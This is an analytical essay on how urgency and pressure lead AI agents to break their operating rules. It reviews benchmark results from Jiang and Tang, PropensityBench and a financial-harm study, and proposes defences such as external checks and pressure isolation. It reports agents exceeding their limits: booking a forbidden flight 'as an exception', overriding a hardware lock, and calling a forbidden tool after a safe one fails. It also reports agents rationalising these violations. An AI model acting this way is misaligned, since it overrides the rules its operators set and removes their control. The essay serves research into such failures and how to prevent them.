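It may help to convert the time budget into something the agent can count. If the robot can spare 30 seconds and its language model needs five for each simulated run, the software can set a limit of six runs, equivalent to a turn limit, and report how many remain. The agent then only has to decide which six runs are worth doing, which doesn't require a sense of time.

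A repeated reminder to hurry would be a worse choice than the countdown, even though agents closed more deals with it. The reminder was the same at every turn, so the pressure on the robot to stop simulating would be as strong at the start as at the end. The reminder could also affect more than the robot's speed.

### Urgency and broken rules

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) tested whether agents follow their rules when the rules get in the way of the task. They used 1,000 cases adapted from three existing tests, on travel planning, web browsing and software tools, plus a set of medical scenarios they wrote. Each case had a low-pressure and a high-pressure version.

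The safety score is the average share of the applicable rules that an agent followed at each step. The goal score is the share of tasks in which it achieved the goal, even by breaking a rule. If a task was impossible within the rules, a justified refusal counted as success. These are the results for agents with no added protection:

| Model | Safety, low pressure | Safety, high pressure | Goal, low pressure | Goal, high pressure |
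|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

Every model followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang argue that the agents traded safety for success. That fits GPT-4o, whose goal score rose by 8 points, and perhaps Llama. The other three got worse on both scores, so they gained nothing overall from breaking rules.

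In one travel case, the user has to be in Tokyo by 9 a.m. and the rules forbid flying. In both versions of the case, the agent searches the trains and finds that the fastest arrives five hours late. It then reports that no permitted route exists in the low-pressure version, but books a flight "as an exception" in the version that stresses urgency.

The two versions of this case have the same deadline, rule and trains, so the urgent wording is the most likely reason for the difference. But this is a single pair, chosen as an illustration, and the study as a whole doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. In many of the tasks, the user's goal conflicted with the rules, and some tasks could not be completed without breaking one. The pressure also came from failing tools and rising stakes. In the low-pressure medical example, a parent wants an antibiotic for a feverish child. In the high-pressure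 one, the patient is isolated and getting worse, and the agent overrides a hardware lock to save a life. Some people would want the agent to do this, so a lower safety score doesn't always mean a worse decision.

### Does reasoning make it worse?

Jiang and Tang had GPT-4o read the agents' reasoning and score, from 0 to 5, how far they tried to justify breaking a rule. The scores rose from 1.6 for Qwen3-8B to 4.6 for GPT-4o. Jiang and Tang conclude that better reasoning speeds up the decline, because capable models produce better justifications for breaking rules.

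The excuses appear to be real, since human readers agreed with GPT-4o's scoring about 92% of the time on a sample of 300. It is much less certain that reasoning causes the violations. Llama-3-70B had a higher excuse score than Qwen3-32B but lost only 3 points of safety under pressure, while Qwen3-32B lost 13. The two models with the highest excuse scores also followed the most rules under high pressure. The comparison covers only five models, and they differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

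Having an agent criticise its plan before carrying it out is a more direct test. With self-criticism, GPT-4o's safety score under high pressure fell from 54.5% to 52.9%, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 32.8% to 33.4%. Both changes are tiny, so they don't show that self-criticism is harmful, but they also give no reason to rely on it.

### A test with a failing safe option

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 979 tasks in areas such as cybersecurity, each with a safe tool and a forbidden one that would do the same job. The safe tool always returned an error. The agent then received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, with up to 12 turns to respond to each. The researchers ran every task with six kinds of pressure, including time pressure.

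The time messages cover deadlines from more than six months away to less than an hour. The underlying scale also has a level with no pressure and a final, catastrophic one, but the messages don't use either. This table shows how often some of the models used the forbidden tool:

| Model | Before any pressure message | By the end, time pressure | By the end, average of all six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
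| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 80.2% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 81.8% | 79.0% |

Across all 12 models, the average was 18.6% without pressure and 46.4% with time pressure. The other five kinds of pressure gave averages between 42.8% and 49.0%, so the effect of time pressure was similar to theirs.

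Some of the increase would have happened without any pressure, because a full run gives the agent up to 156 turns instead of 12. An agent with a constant 1% chance of using the forbidden tool at each turn would do so in 11% of 12-turn runs and 79% of 156-turn runs. The extra turns can't explain all of the increase, though. Over all kinds of pressure, 8.5% of GPT-4o's violations came before the first message and 22.3% directly after it, although both periods had the same maximum number of turns. Either the message had an effect or the agent had begun to infer that the safe tool would never work. A comparison group that received neutral messages would help to separate these explanations.

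As the deadline in the time messages got closer, the stated losses also grew, the monitoring became more frequent and the senders became more senior. Even the shortest deadlines left an agent far more time than it needs to call a tool. The test therefore measures how agents respond to urgent wording and high stakes, not how they act when they have too little time to think.

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, over 99% of the answers were no. An agent that correctly lists a rule among its assumptions before acting may still break it.

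Explicit pressure doesn't affect every model this way. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) put newer models in simulated economies. GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 11.4% of cases when nobody asked it to, 11.3% when the user asked and 9.4% when another character pressed it to. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the corresponding rates were 29.5%, 43.1% and 48.1%. None of this pressure was specifically about time.

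### Checks that urgency can't skip

One remedy is to have separate software check every action against the rules. The agent can't waive this check, even when the nurse says "hurry".

Jiang and Tang tested a verifier that examines the plan before the agent carries it out. In preliminary tests, it improved results by only 3.2%. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, checks that block actions did somewhat better on office tasks but slightly reduced task completion. Neither study varied a deadline.

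The check takes time, and delay does harm here. Suppose the check takes five seconds, each second of delay loses 0.1 points, and breaking the rule would do 100 points of harm. The check then loses half a point per errand, so it is worthwhile if it prevents a violation more than once in 200 errands. If the patient is deteriorating and each second loses 2 points, it has to prevent a violation more than once in 10 errands.

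As with simulation, the robot can avoid much of this delay by doing the work in advance or on the way, for example by confirming overnight which storerooms it may enter. In emergencies where the rule itself is the problem, a named person could be allowed to override it. The agent shouldn't have that power, since the Tokyo agent's "exception" was such an override.

### An assessor that doesn't see the deadline

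Jiang and Tang also tested what they call pressure isolation. In one call, the language model reads the user's messages and the error logs, removes the emotional language and writes a short summary of the facts. In a second call, it plans the task from that summary alone.

| Model | Safety under high pressure, ordinary agent | With isolation | Goal under high pressure, ordinary agent | With isolation |
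|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8% | 35.4% | 11.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.8% | 55.8% | 58.5% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 56.1% | 69.0% | 63.2% |

Isolation clearly helped Gemini, but the gains for the other two models were small. Repeating the rules prominently in the instructions worked better for Qwen3-32B, raising its safety score to 40.9%, but lowered GPT-4o's score. Jiang and Tang say the results confirm that violations come from perceived pressure, not the difficulty of the task. But GPT-4o's safety score still fell 14.6 points between low and high pressure with isolation, compared with 16.6 without it, so either most of the decline had another cause or the summary still conveyed the pressure.

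The same idea could protect a self-assessment, though nobody seems to have tested it. The robot can't ignore the deadline, because the chance of success depends on it, but it can split the work. A language model whose prompt mentions neither the deadline nor any need to hurry estimates that the errand has an 80% chance of succeeding and will take between five and nine minutes, with all durations equally likely. A simple program then adds the deadline. If seven minutes are left, half of the successful trips will finish in time, so the chance of succeeding in time is 40%.

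This arrangement needs an extra model call, which uses some of the available time. An assessor that isn't told the deadline may also take too long, so a timer has to stop it. The summary may also leave out an important fact. For example, "Her wound is bleeding, please hurry" adds pressure, but it also includes a fact that changes how a refusal would affect the patient.

### Thresholds set beforehand

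The hospital can also decide in advance how likely success must be before the robot goes. With the earlier storeroom values, the threshold is 67% when refusing does no harm and 50% when refusing loses 5 points. The robot could store both thresholds and let the nurse choose between "routine" and "urgent".

A single fixed threshold of 67% would be simpler, but it would make the robot refuse at 60% even when the patient's wound is open and the robot should go. Several preset levels reduce this problem but can't cover every emergency.

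Urgency is a legitimate reason to lower the threshold, but not to raise the estimate. If the facts and the time available are the same, the robot should report 60% whether the nurse is calm or shouting. Researchers could test whether an agent does this by asking it for estimates on the same task with and without urgent wording, while keeping the deadline and the number of simulated runs fixed. They could then vary the number of runs, and later whether the agent sees a clock, to measure each effect separately.

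An agent also has to keep to a preset threshold under repeated pressure. In Sehwag and colleagues' test, an agent could give up on the task, but it then received the next message. GPT-4o gave up at 52% of the pressure levels and still used the forbidden tool in 46% of the runs. After refusing, the robot should keep its answer if the nurse only repeats "hurry", which gives it no new information, but recalculate if she says that the porter has unlocked the door.
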